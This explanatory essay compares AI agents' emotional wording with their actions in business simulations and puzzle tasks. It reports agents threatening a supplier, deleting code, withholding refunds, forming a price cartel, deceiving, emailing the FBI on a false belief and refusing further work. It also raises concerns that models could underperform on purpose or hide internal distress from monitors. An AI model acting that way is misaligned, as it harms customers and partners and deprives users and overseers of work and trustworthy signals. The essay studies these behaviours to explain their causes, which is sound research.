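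Both Gemini traces are gloomy, but they express it differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote like a worried shopkeeper, while Flash wrote like a character in a science-fiction story. Flash had also gone through hundreds of reminders by then, so the harness may explain the difference as well as training does. One trace from each model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The later Claude models are the biggest problem for the character explanation, because a fixed document can't by itself account for the swing from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and back towards deception in Fable 5. Anthropic might have revised the document or given it more weight in training for one model than for another. It might also have changed the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so that the profit-seeking they rewarded sometimes overrode the character.

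Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 behaved well mainly to avoid bad consequences. If so, its good conduct came from caution rather than a character trait. Running the model with and without the tool for reporting unfair behavior would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Wording and the decision to act

Most of the controlled evidence concerns what models write. The actions that worried people, such as threatening a supplier or deleting a project, have to be considered separately, because agents have behaved both harmlessly and harmfully whether their language was dramatic or calm.

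| | No drastic or harmful action | Drastic or harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| **Dramatic wording** | Claude Sonnet 4's "nuclear" refund crisis; Gemma's answers to the puzzles | Haiku's threats to its supplier; Gemini deleting its own code |
| **Calm wording** | o3-mini's repeated announcements | Opus 4.6's withheld refunds and price cartel |

Soligo and colleagues mostly observed self-criticism rather than changes in what the models did. In one of a few exceptions, a Gemini Flash model refused to keep trying, telling the user, "I will no longer attempt to generate a prompt based on your feedback". The researchers worry that more capable models could withhold effort on tasks they find frustrating.

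*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports experiments that measured both a model's wording and its conduct. Repeated rejection raised the model's frustration ratings in all three settings that used it, and also made the model break rules more often. Fine-tuning reduced the rise in frustration by 1.78 points, with a plausible range of 1.12 to 2.46. But rejection did not make the model worse at a different task, correcting errors in arithmetic.

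A bad experience can thus change both a model's tone and its behavior in one setting but leave its work unharmed in another, so it is risky to treat distressed language as a general warning of bad conduct, or calm language as a sign of safety. Training can also remove distressed language without fixing the underlying problem. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma and found that their fix had reduced signs of negative emotion inside the model as well as in its answers. Retraining only the layers from 40 on did little, while retraining layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as retraining all of them. They warn that a more capable model might learn to hide such states instead.

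False beliefs probably contributed more to the drastic decisions in the vending runs than tone did. Post-training could have made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's email to the FBI calmer and more polite, but the agent would still have reported a crime over a $2 fee. To avoid that, it would have had to check whether the business had closed.

The available tools matter too. A model with Gemma's tone and Haiku's email account might have written desperate letters, or none at all.

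### What the makers do not disclose

Soligo and colleagues had Gemma's weights, but not the details of how Google trained it or any saved versions between the base model and the finished one. They could therefore show that post-training increased Gemma's distress, but not which data or training step was responsible. They did not have even the base model for Gemini. Google called Gemini's coding loops a bug but did not give a cause.

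Anthropic publishes its intentions for Claude's character and studies of what goes on inside some of its models. Outsiders can't see the training data, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, or how these changed between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview but could discuss only what the model's system card contained. OpenAI withholds the full reasoning of its models.

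A developer could settle much of this by saving a model at each stage of training and running every saved version from the same failed restocking. Threats that appeared only after character training would have a different source from threats already present in the base model's continuations. Outsiders could start with OLMo, because its developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. Soligo and colleagues suggest using it to find which part of post-training makes a model calmer when its answers are rejected.
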